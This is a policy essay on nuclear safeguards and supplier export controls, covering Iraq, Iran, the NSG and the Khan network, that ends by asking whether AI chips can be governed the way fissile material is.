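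After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to divert its declared reactor fuel as well. Under a crash programme, its scientists would extract the highly enriched uranium and make a single bomb within months. The Gulf War stopped them in January 1991. The IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

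Intelligence agencies had missed much of the programme too. Coalition aircraft bombed Tarmiya during the war without knowing what the plant was for. Inspectors made the main discoveries after the UN Security Council gave them the right, in April 1991, to go anywhere in the defeated country. Information from a defector and American intelligence pointed them to the calutrons. In June, Iraqi guards fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks carrying the equipment away, and in July Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme. In September, a team in Baghdad found documents on weapon design, and Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days when it refused to hand them over.

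By 1991 Tarmiya had produced only a small amount of low-enriched uranium, so Iraq was not close to building a bomb from uranium it had enriched itself. But it had built a programme employing thousands of people while the IAEA regularly found Iraq's declared material in order.

The agency's 35-member Board of Governors responded in 1992 by reaffirming that the agency could demand a special inspection at an undeclared site. The standard agreement already included this power, but inspectors had not used it to search for hidden plants. The Board also set an earlier deadline for states to submit design information about new facilities. The old rule normally required it at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a state could legally build most of an enrichment plant without telling anyone. The new rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to report a facility as soon as it decides to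 build it. Supplier governments adopted the dual-use list in 1992 as well, and the Board approved the model for the Additional Protocol in 1997.

### What the Additional Protocol added

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state mainly reports on nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Under an Additional Protocol, it must also report related activities, including uranium mining, enrichment and reprocessing research (even without nuclear material), the manufacture of centrifuge parts, exports of items on the trigger list, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It must list every building on a nuclear site and describe its use. Under such a protocol, Iraq would have had to declare the buildings that housed the calutrons at Tuwaitha or lie about them, and inspectors could have asked to enter.

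This right to visit is called complementary access. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours to see another building at a site they are already visiting. They can also ask to visit places outside nuclear sites to resolve a question or an inconsistency. The state may shield commercial or security secrets during the visit. Inspectors need a reason to go to a particular place, so the right is much weaker than the one they had in Iraq after 1991.

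Inspectors often use cotton wipes to collect traces of uranium and plutonium from walls and equipment. Handling either material releases particles far too small to see, which can survive careful cleaning. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single particle and tell whether its uranium is natural or enriched, and to what level. Highly enriched uranium is very hard to explain away in a building where nobody is supposed to have any. The method works only once somebody has identified the building. Sampling air or soil across a whole country remains largely an idea, and modern centrifuge plants leak very little.

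The IAEA decides where to concentrate by studying how each state could most plausibly get material for a bomb. Its analysts estimate how long each route would take, whether the state diverts declared fuel or builds a hidden plant. The agency classes a route as near-term if the state could complete it within two years, and devotes more effort to short routes and sensitive materials. It also combines states' declarations with satellite images, trade data and published research. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states.

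By 30 June 2025, according to the same account, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had Additional Protocols in force. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) records that Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026. The protocol is voluntary, and some states with significant nuclear industries are outside it. Brazil, for example, enriches uranium but had no protocol in force in mid-2025.

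The protocol affects what the IAEA is prepared to certify. For 2024, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. For another 61 of them, it vouched only for the declared material because it had not finished evaluating whether anything was undeclared. It also vouched only for declared material in 31 states without a protocol. It drew no conclusion for 15 states that still used an outdated simplified agreement, written for countries with little or no nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT admit inspectors only to facilities they choose to offer, and India, Israel and Pakistan admit them only to particular sites and materials.

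### Who found the hidden programmes

The table covers the best-known cases after Iraq. For Iran it lists only two of several.

| State | What it had not declared | How it came to light | What inspectors contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992 | Some of its plutonium separation | IAEA laboratory analysis, then US satellite images | Showed that the declaration was false |
| Iran, 2002 | Enrichment plant at Natanz | An exiled opposition group, in public | Found traces of enriched uranium and investigated their origin |
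| Libya, 2003 | Centrifuge programme | US and British intelligence, then Libya's own admission | Listed the equipment and checked its removal |
| South Korea, 2004 | Small enrichment experiments | The government, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol | Checked the account and the quantities |
| Syria, 2007 | A reactor at Dair Alzour | Israeli intelligence, before Israel bombed it | Found uranium particles and judged that it was very likely a reactor |
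| Iran, 2009 | Enrichment plant at Fordow | Iran declared it days before the United States, Britain and France revealed it; Western intelligence agencies had tracked the site for years | Inspected the plant |

North Korea is the inspectors' clearest success. In 1992 it told them that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Separated plutonium slowly accumulates americium, so the proportion of americium shows when the separation took place. The inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, and the plutonium did not match the waste supposedly from the same work. American satellite images then showed what seemed to be disguised waste stores. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993, and North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that withdrawal, left for good in 2003, and tested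 a bomb in 2006. Detection gave other governments more than a decade's warning, but they did not prevent the bomb. Inspectors have been absent since 2009, though the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists readiness to return among the agency's aims.

In most of the other cases, someone other than the inspectors supplied the location. Libya had a safeguards agreement while it was buying centrifuges from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, but inspectors did not discover the purchases. In Syria, inspectors arrived only in 2008, after the government had cleared the site and put up a new building. As of October 2025 they were still trying to determine what had happened there, and UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025) described renewed inspection efforts.

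Inspectors are particularly good at turning a tip into evidence that other governments will accept. In 2018 Israel publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. The IAEA used complementary access there and at two other undeclared locations, Varamin and Marivan, in 2019 and 2020, and found man-made uranium particles at all three. Iran was applying the Additional Protocol at the time. Without it, the agency would have had to attempt a special inspection to get in.

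Intelligence can also be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments said that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors, back in the country since November 2002, reported that they had found no evidence of this and that documents about a supposed uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. The inspectors were right. They had far more access than inspectors had in the 1980s, and their predecessors had spent years dismantling the old programme.

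Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the list of discovered programmes, because nobody knows how many remain hidden or how many governments gave up the idea for fear of discovery. The known cases do suggest that routine inspection makes it risky to misuse declared plants, and that finding secret plants usually takes national intelligence as well as inspection.

### What inspection costs

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other verification visits at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 38 people on an average day. The agency had about 55,600 pieces of equipment and other assets on its safeguards register in mid-2025, bought for over €259 million.

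The IAEA spends roughly €160 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, and member states add voluntary contributions. That is about €120,000 per location on average, although a reprocessing plant costs far more to inspect than a hospital with a little uranium. The total is around half a percent of the estimated capital cost of the Colossus 2 data centre. Even so, governments are reluctant to pay more. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* provides for no nominal increase, so inflation will reduce what the money buys while the amount of material under safeguards keeps growing. The agency also expects that, from the late 2020s, replacing its equipment will cost more than members have contributed for this in the past.

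### Iran since June 2025

Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016, then stopped in February 2021. Inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges but kept visiting the enrichment plants and measuring the uranium. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month.

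The last good account of Iran's uranium dates from that moment. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to the Board in June 2026, estimates the stock on 13 June 2025 as follows:

| Enrichment of the uranium | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |
| In other chemical forms, all levels | 834.4 kg |
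| **Total** | **9,874.9 kg** |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, and worked out the rest from Iran's information and the plants' operating records. A significant quantity is about 42 kilograms at 60 percent enrichment, so the stock amounts to more than ten significant quantities.

Iran passed a law in July 2025 suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted a resolution requesting detailed reports on the stockpile. Iran still admitted inspectors to sites that the bombing had not affected, as the IAEA (2026) told its Board in March. A second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency once more stopped its work in the country. Inspectors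 returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the start of June.

Bushehr was also the only place inspectors visited in the quarter before the Board's November meeting, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Its reactor is a lesser concern because a power reactor's spent fuel would need reprocessing before anyone could use it in a weapon. For everything else, the agency depends largely on satellite images. In early 2026, these showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. Such images can't show what the vehicles carry or how much uranium remains inside.

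The agency cannot currently verify how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is, or whether enrichment has stopped. It also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, and even a small hidden plant could finish enriching Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium to weapons grade. Inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

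Iran argues that the attacks and the threat of more make normal safeguards legally untenable and physically unworkable. The IAEA accepts that the situation is unprecedented, and its Director General, Rafael Grossi, has repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities. But the agency insists that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. Murphy reports that at the November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran may also be refusing because its enemies might find out where to strike if it told inspectors exactly where the uranium was.

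The timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, but by November 2026 inspectors had not seen this stock for 17 months. If they return, they will have to find the containers and measure them again. If some uranium is missing, they may struggle to determine whether the bombing buried or dispersed it, or whether Iran moved it.

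## How supplier countries control equipment exports

A state that wants to build a hidden enrichment plant must buy abroad any parts its own industry can't make, and the governments of the selling countries can block such sales. Supplier governments have coordinated their refusals since the 1970s, first through the trigger list and, since 1992, also through the dual-use list.

Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, writes that any export control system assumes governments can define the goods, know whom to keep them from, and can stop the goods from reaching those buyers. Lists define the goods, licensing officers judge the buyer, and customs officers and prosecutors deal with exporters who ignore the rules. Export controls on AI chips rest on the same assumptions.

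### The treaty and the trigger list

Article III.2 of the NPT forbids members to supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards. The same condition applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissile material. The treaty does not list this equipment, so two governments could disagree about whether a particular pump is covered.

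Between 1971 and 1974, officials from 15 supplier governments met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to settle what the NPT's rule on nuclear exports meant. They also wanted common conditions of sale, so that no country would lose orders by being stricter than its competitors. They agreed on two memoranda, one covering nuclear material and the other equipment (Zangger Committee, 2026). The IAEA published both in September 1974, and together they became known as the trigger list. To buy anything on the list, a country outside the NPT has to promise not to use the material for explosives, accept IAEA safeguards, and require the same safeguards of any non-NPT state it resells to.

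The committee now has 39 members. It has no legal power, so each government puts the list into its own export law. According to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), members also agreed to tell one another confidentially each April what they had exported, or licensed for export, to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty.

Members revise the list by consensus, often after a country has already used the technology. They added details of centrifuge equipment in 1984, when Pakistan had been running centrifuges for several years. Detailed entries for electromagnetic separation, Iraq's main method of enriching uranium, followed in 1994, three years after inspectors found the equipment there.

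### India's test and the 1978 guidelines

India set off a nuclear explosion on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and which used American heavy water. Canada had agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed, and the reactor had no safeguards. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

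The Zangger Committee was a poor forum for a response because it took its authority from the NPT, which France, one of the main suppliers, had refused to join. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, therefore convened a separate group, which became the NSG. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London in 1975, and eight more governments had joined by the time the group published its guidelines in 1978. Under the guidelines, suppliers had to obtain a formal promise from the buyer's government not to use the goods for any nuclear explosion. They also had to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

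The members disagreed about whether a buyer should have to put all its nuclear activities under safeguards or only those that used imported goods. Under the weaker rule, a state outside the NPT could buy an inspected reactor from abroad and legally run an uninspected one next to it. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted the stronger rule. France rejected it because it regarded export rules linked to the NPT as discriminatory.

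### Thirteen years without a meeting

In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) argues from newly opened British government files that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) became a working regime only in the 1990s, though histories usually treat it as a creation of the 1970s. Before then, its members had agreed on a list of controlled items and some conditions of sale, but not on safeguards for all of a buyer's nuclear activities, controls on dual-use goods, or how to share information about suspicious purchases. The full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991.

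France opposed further meetings, partly because it expected developing countries to suspect the suppliers of ganging up on them. President Jimmy Carter's new administration cared mainly about reprocessing and moved the discussion to a separate international study of nuclear fuel. Joseph Nye, the American official in charge, later told Stewart that the study had shelved the safeguards question.

Pakistan was meanwhile buying equipment for centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, had taken home stolen designs and was ordering from Urenco's suppliers. In 1976, British officials learned that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, which set the speed of an electric motor by changing the frequency of its current. The trigger list did not cover inverters because they are also used in lifts and many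 factory machines, although centrifuges need a kind that reaches unusually high frequencies.

Britain had no meeting of supplier countries at which to raise the problem. In October 1978, when Pakistan already had working centrifuges, the British government decided to control inverter exports itself. It then set out to persuade 11 other countries to do the same, including five that it believed made suitable inverters and six that might. It did not approach several others that could probably have made them, including the Soviet Union, China and India. Britain's own Department of Trade accepted the control reluctantly because it feared harming ordinary exports.

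The NSG's own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), confirms that the group was inactive between 1978 and 1991, although its guidelines stayed in place. Stewart thinks regular meetings would probably have made the group a key forum for controlling the goods Pakistan and Iraq were seeking. That is plausible, but meetings would not have removed the obstacles in his files. France preferred informal contacts, and Britain was wary of discussing Pakistan with the Soviet Union, which was a member. Khan's buyers were already at work in 1977, so even a quick agreement might have come too late.

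### Iraq and the dual-use list

The Gulf War brought the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) back together. Its members met in The Hague in March 1991, shortly before inspectors entered Iraq. The talks became more urgent when the inspectors found that Iraq had used unlisted industrial goods to build equipment that was on the nuclear control lists. A working group drew up a second list, covering such goods, in four meetings over nine months, and the NSG adopted it in Warsaw in April 1992. The list had some 65 items, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*.

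Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group, later said that suppliers had known about the dual-use problem long before Iraq, and that the war built support for an early agreement. Stewart's files support his account. Members settled their dispute over safeguards at the same meeting. France had decided in 1991 to join the NPT, so they could agree to sell trigger-list goods to non-nuclear-weapon states only if those states had safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

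| | Trigger list | Dual-use list |
|---|---|---|
| Goods covered | Nuclear material, and equipment especially designed or prepared for nuclear use | Industrial goods that could make a major contribution to a bomb or an uninspected nuclear plant |
| First published | 1974 (Zangger Committee), 1978 (NSG) | 1992 (NSG only) |
| How entries work | Examples that illustrate a general standard | Exact descriptions, often with technical thresholds |
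| Promise required | From the buyer's government | From the end user |
| Safeguards | Required on all nuclear activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state | A factor in the decision |

### Following an inverter through the system

Inverters are now on the dual-use list, which calls them frequency changers. Among other conditions, the entry covers models that run at 600 hertz or more and hold their frequency to within 0.2 percent. Mains electricity runs at 50 or 60 hertz, and most factory motors need far less than 600. Several manufacturers limit their standard models to 599 hertz so that ordinary customers don't need a licence.

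Suppose a manufacturer in an NSG country receives an order for 200 listed inverters from a foreign company that says it builds textile machines. The manufacturer applies to its own government for a licence, because the NSG does not issue licences or decide collectively on applications. Under the dual-use guidelines, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), the government should obtain a statement from the end user of how and where the inverters will be used before it approves the sale. It should also obtain an assurance that nobody will use the inverters, or copies of them, in nuclear explosives or in a nuclear plant that lacks the required safeguards.

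Licensing officers then judge whether the order makes sense. A textile firm may not need 200 inverters, or such fast ones. The officers consider whether the buyer has taken part in secret procurement, whether another government has refused exports to it, and whether its country's controls are good enough to prevent resale. They also consider the country's nonproliferation record and whether all its peaceful nuclear activities are under safeguards.

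Much of this end-use check consists of reviewing documents. Some governments also send staff to visit buyers before or after delivery, though the guidelines do not require it, and a buyer can move an inverter the day after a visit. The IAEA does not track dual-use goods as it tracks uranium, and after export the supplier must often rely mostly on the buyer's word about how the inverters are used.

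If the government refuses the licence, it notifies the other members. Another member that receives the same order must consult the refusing government before approving it. This rule against undercutting makes it harder for a buyer to go from country to country until one agrees. It also reassures companies that a competitor will not quietly fill the order they had to turn down. But the second government may still grant the licence after consulting. The rule also works only if the refusal notice arrives in time. Stewart found that members soon complained of delays, and by 1994 they were planning a computerised system.

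An inverter built specially for centrifuges would be on the trigger list instead, and the stricter conditions of that list would apply.

Changes to the lists can take years to reach national law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) explains that members publish agreed changes after each annual meeting, but send them to the IAEA for official publication only every three years. Each government chooses whether to act on the annual version or wait for the official one. The IAEA published the changes from 2023, 2024 and 2025 together in April 2026, so an exporter in one member country may have needed a licence for an item that a competitor in another could still export without one.

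### Catch-all controls

Buyers as well as sellers can use a threshold to work out which goods are not controlled. In 2004 the NSG's members therefore agreed that their laws should also require a licence for unlisted goods that are, or may be, intended for use in connection with a nuclear explosive. An exporter normally needs no licence for a 599-hertz inverter, but does need one if the government warns that the buyer works for a weapons programme.

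It is hard to decide how much an exporter must know about a forbidden use before it needs a licence. European Union law requires a licence when the authorities have told the exporter of such a use, and an exporter who already knows of one must report it. Each member state may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. In May 2026 the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) listed at least a dozen states that had done so, including Austria, Italy and Sweden. Germany, France and the Netherlands, which have large engineering industries, had not. A company in Vienna with doubts about a customer may therefore need a licence that a company in Munich with the same doubts does not.

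Catch-all controls also depend heavily on intelligence. A small valve manufacturer cannot know that a trading company is a front unless an official tells it. If the government then refuses the sale, the guidelines encourage it to tell other members but do not require it to.

### India's exemption

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) decides by consensus, so any member can block a change to its guidelines. The guidelines are not legally binding, and consensus means that no government is expected to apply rules it never accepted. The group can still relax its rules when a powerful member wants it to.

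After 1992 the condition on safeguards shut India out of most nuclear trade. India had never joined the NPT, had tested weapons again in 1998, and would not open its military plants to inspectors. In 2005 the United States, which wanted closer relations with India, promised to seek an exception. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and several other NSG members objected but gave way under heavy American pressure. In September 2008 the group allowed its members to sell trigger-list goods to India for civilian facilities under safeguards. India pledged to separate its civilian and military programmes, sign an Additional Protocol and continue its voluntary moratorium on testing.

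Supporters of the exemption argued that India would not give up its weapons anyway, and that the deal would bring more of its reactors under inspection. India did agree to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. Critics replied that India had received the main commercial benefit of the NPT without joining it, and that imported fuel would free its own scarce uranium for weapons. They also predicted that other countries would want the same treatment. Pakistan did ask for it, and China went on to build more reactors there, saying that a contract signed before it joined the NSG in 2004 covered them.

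The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 exemption let suppliers sell India goods that were as dangerous as before, and the decision depended on which countries were friendly with India. The group was formed in response to India's nuclear test, and its members now trade with India, though India is still not a member. The group has continued to discuss the 2008 decision at its annual meetings.

### The Khan network

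Khan began as a buyer for Pakistan and became a seller. From the late 1980s his network of businessmen and workshops in several countries supplied centrifuge designs, parts or both to Iran, Libya and North Korea. For Libya, a factory in Malaysia made many of the parts, and a trading company in Dubai shipped them. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the NSG, so licensing officers in member countries saw at most some orders for metal and machine tools from apparently ordinary firms, and never an order for the finished parts.

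American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In October 2003 the German-owned ship *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya when authorities diverted it to an Italian port. Two months later Libya announced that it was giving up its programme. The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state, including those outside the suppliers' groups, to control exports that could help others build nuclear weapons. The NSG adopted its catch-all rule the same year.

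Khan's network traded for more than a decade despite supplier controls. But its customers did badly out of the trade, according to the political scientist Alexander Montgomery in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. Khan's stolen plans were incomplete, described a machine that Urenco had already abandoned, and came without its designers' practical knowledge. Libya and Iran also received used and broken parts, and Khan himself said that neither country had the infrastructure, trained staff or know-how. Because all the customers used similar parts, learning about one programme helped intelligence agencies find and sabotage others.

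Khan's network may well have slowed its customers, but at least some of them still ended up with a working centrifuge plant. Montgomery's conclusion that the spread of centrifuges through Khan was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation is therefore too generous. Pakistan, the first country to use the stolen designs, has the bomb. North Korea's first nuclear test used plutonium, but centrifuges have since added to its stock of fissile material. Iran's programme also started with Khan's machines and went on to produce the stock of 60 percent enriched uranium that inspectors can no longer verify.

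### Kemp's case against relying on controls

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the US State Department, studied how countries fared when they developed centrifuges themselves instead of buying the technology, as Khan's customers did. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies of how hard the task was. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that his research covered 21 programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, among them Pakistan and Iran.

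Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources" (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). He thinks many or most of today's developing countries could find such resources. In the 1950s, building a centrifuge took the best engineering tools available. The requirements for the basic 1960s design have stayed the same while ordinary manufacturing has improved, and Kemp argues that the technical barrier had mostly disappeared by the 1980s.

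A simple centrifuge does not require goods on export control lists. Kemp concludes that nearly any state could make one without foreign help and without materials that suppliers could realistically control. Refusing an export therefore inconveniences a state that wants a better centrifuge, or wants one sooner, but does not stop a state that is content with a modest design. Because centrifuge plants are also hard to detect, he argues that governments can no longer rely on institutions built around technology and should address the reasons states want the bomb.

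According to Kemp, the one remaining obstacle is that a state has to know how to run a research programme. Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed for political and bureaucratic reasons, and technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. Kemp expects these weaknesses to hold back only a few future programmes.

His evidence is stronger on making centrifuges than on making bombs. A few centrifuges in a laboratory can't enrich enough uranium for a weapon. A state needs many more that run reliably together, a supply of uranium hexafluoride, and a place to hide everything. Several countries in his study, such as Italy and Sweden, had strong engineering industries, and most stopped before building weapons. Their programs show that developing centrifuges was cheap, but are weaker evidence about whether a poorer state could finish a secret plant while other governments were trying to stop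 it.

### The replies

Montgomery replies to Kemp that acquiring a technology is only the first step. Engineers also need tacit knowledge, which they learn by practice and can't get from a drawing. Their organisation must be able to experiment, find its mistakes and make its own parts. Montgomery cites research that counts at least 14 transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, with limited success overall. States that ask for such help are often least able to use it. Personalist dictatorships, for example, seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often.

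Export controls add to these difficulties. When a supplier country refuses an export, engineers have to redesign the machine around parts they can get, or set up a factory to make the parts they had expected to buy. A capable organisation solves these problems in months, but a badly run one may never do so. Kemp and Montgomery agree on this but disagree about how many states belong to each group.

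Controls can also gain time, which Evans lists among their purposes, and the longer a secret programme takes, the more likely other governments are to discover it. If their chance of discovering it were 20 percent each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would discover a two-year programme 36 percent of the time (1 − 0.8²) and a six-year programme 74 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). These durations come from Kemp, who estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, whereas countries that developed a simpler machine themselves took two years on average.

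The same figures also weaken Montgomery's argument. Pakistan was slow largely because it chose a difficult imported design, and a state that had learned from Pakistan's experience would build the simple machine at home. It would finish sooner and buy less abroad, leaving fewer orders for intelligence agencies to trace. The exposure of Khan's customers is good evidence that buying is risky, but it is little evidence about a state that does not buy.

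Another reply is that few of the countries that could build a bomb have done so. Montgomery takes this as a reason to doubt that new technology will lead many more countries to quickly build nuclear weapons. This is a fair answer to alarm about proliferation, but it is a weak defence of export controls. If Italy and Sweden were able to build a bomb and stopped anyway, export controls did not stop them. Kemp attributes their restraint to security ties, economic interest and the disrepute of nuclear weapons.

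### What would settle the disagreement

The two views predict different things about programmes that meet serious controls:

| Evidence | If Kemp is right | If his critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed by similar states before and after 1992 | About the same, or shorter | Longer after 1992 |
| What a buyer did after a refusal | Made the part or changed the design within months | Lost years, or gave up |
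| Programmes that used no controlled imports | Quick, even in states with modest industry | Slow, or stuck at a few test machines |
| First clue to a secret programme | Rarely a purchase | Often a purchase |

A fair comparison would match states by industrial strength, quality of organisation and determination to get the bomb. Otherwise, a programme that failed because of poor management or stopped for political reasons would look like a success for export controls.

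The refusal notices that NSG members send one another would be useful evidence because they record who tried to buy what, and governments could sometimes find out what the buyer did next. But the notices are confidential, and the NSG says that almost all refusals have concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes, so they would contain little about other states. Records from abandoned programmes are more accessible. Inspectors went through Iraq's after 1991 and Libya's after 2003, and could see which delays came from missing parts and which the engineers had caused themselves.

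No state with modest industry is publicly known to have tried, in secret and without outside help, to build a centrifuge plant under the controls in force since 1992. Such a case would be the most informative. Iran, Libya and North Korea all had Khan's help, and most of the countries in Kemp's study started before the dual-use list existed. A state that had succeeded without leaving a trail of purchases would be the hardest to find, so the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that the controls prevent such programs.

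## Whether AI chips can play the part of fissile material

Most proposals for a nuclear-style regime for AI give the AI chip the role that highly enriched uranium and plutonium have in the control of bombs. An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models in data centres. The case for controlling it rests on four premises:

1. A frontier training run needs very many advanced chips.
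2. Only a few firms can make them.
3. The governments of the countries where those firms operate will cooperate.
4. Those governments can keep chips from forbidden users, even after a legitimate sale.

If all four are true, a handful of governments can decide who trains the most capable models. If chips are easily diverted after the sale, or a rival can make its own, they can only make training slower and more expensive for others.

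### Uranium or centrifuge

Sastry and colleagues compare uranium and chips in an appendix on the "compute-uranium analogy". Making chips corresponds to producing yellowcake, and training a model corresponds to enriching uranium. All of these steps are long, difficult and expensive, and outsiders could monitor them. Uranium and chips also have numerical measures of quality, such as enrichment level for uranium and operations per watt for chips.

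In this version, the chip corresponds to yellowcake, which the nuclear regime supervises only lightly. But Sastry and colleagues correct the analogy in a footnote. A chip processes data as an enrichment plant processes uranium, so it corresponds to the machine rather than the material. They therefore also compare a single chip with a centrifuge and a data centre with an enrichment plant. The table extends that comparison in both directions.

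| Making a bomb | Training a model |
|---|---|
| Machine tools and special materials | Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon |
| Workshop that makes centrifuges | Chip factory |
| Centrifuge | AI chip |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre |
| Highly enriched uranium | Model weights |

AI chips are more like centrifuges than fissile material, and this affects what controls on them can do. A stock of highly enriched uranium is enough for a limited number of bombs, and a state that uses it up has to get more. A centrifuge keeps producing for as long as it runs, and so does a chip, so one smuggled shipment of chips can serve for several training runs in a row.

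Inspectors also can't check a data centre's output the way they check an enrichment plant's, because no conservation law connects the data that enters with the model that leaves, as one does for uranium. A chip looks the same whether its owner trained a customer-service model or a forbidden one. An official who licenses a chip sale therefore has to judge the buyer and the stated use, much as one who licenses 200 inverters does. This makes chip rules resemble the NSG's dual-use list more than the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material.

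Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who also worked on the Sastry paper, argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that one advantage of controlling chips is that states can't easily stockpile them, because each generation goes out of date within years or even months. A country cut off from new chips would soon fall behind. This is right about a race for the lead, but an old chip still performs as many operations as it did when new, so a state that wants a particular capability and doesn't mind getting it late can keep using its old stock.

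Chip factories are a longer-lasting concern. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, warns that they could supply chips for many years. It singles out the risk that a country joins the agreement, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws. North Korea did something similar when it left the NPT with its plutonium plants intact.

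Sastry and colleagues state several other limits to the analogy. Officials can infer a fairly narrow set of uses from enriched uranium, but a capable model has a great many uses. Chips are not radioactive, so customs officers can't find them with the detectors they use for nuclear material. And anyone who obtains a released model can skip the training, a shortcut that has no nuclear parallel.

### How many chips a training run takes

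Several governments have used 10²⁶ operations of training compute as the threshold for extra scrutiny of a model. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, it would complete 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a developer would need about 32,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ in that time. Sastry and colleagues calculated in 2024 that renting this much computing would cost at least $100 million.

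Large-scale AI training requires advanced silicon chips, much as a bomb requires fissile material. Nobody has a practical alternative. Quantum computers are poorly suited to training AI models, and optical computing is mostly speculative.

But a developer can replace good chips with a larger number of worse ones. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion of the same operations a second, so the run that takes 32,000 H100s would take about 217,000 H20s at the same utilisation. The H20s would cost more and need more electricity, and the developer would struggle to keep so many chips working together, but the run would still be possible. Sastry and colleagues add that nothing fundamental rules out training on large numbers of linked gaming processors, though when they wrote, they thought it infeasible across widely scattered machines.

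Reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent will not explode in any quantity, so a state has to enrich it further to make a bomb. A limit on chip quality has no such physical basis, and mainly determines how much a buyer has to spend to get round it.

The premise also covers only some dangerous models. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than specialists can, took less than 10²³ operations, which about 32 H100s could do in 90 days on the assumptions above. Sastry and colleagues accept that chip controls can't reliably reach small, specialised models. Belfield confines his proposals to the largest general models and assumes that more computing will keep improving them. He points out that GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and expects another jump of that size to be possible by 2030. He concedes that his proposals would lose much of their purpose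 if extra computing stopped improving models, or if developers found much more efficient methods.

### Who can make the chips

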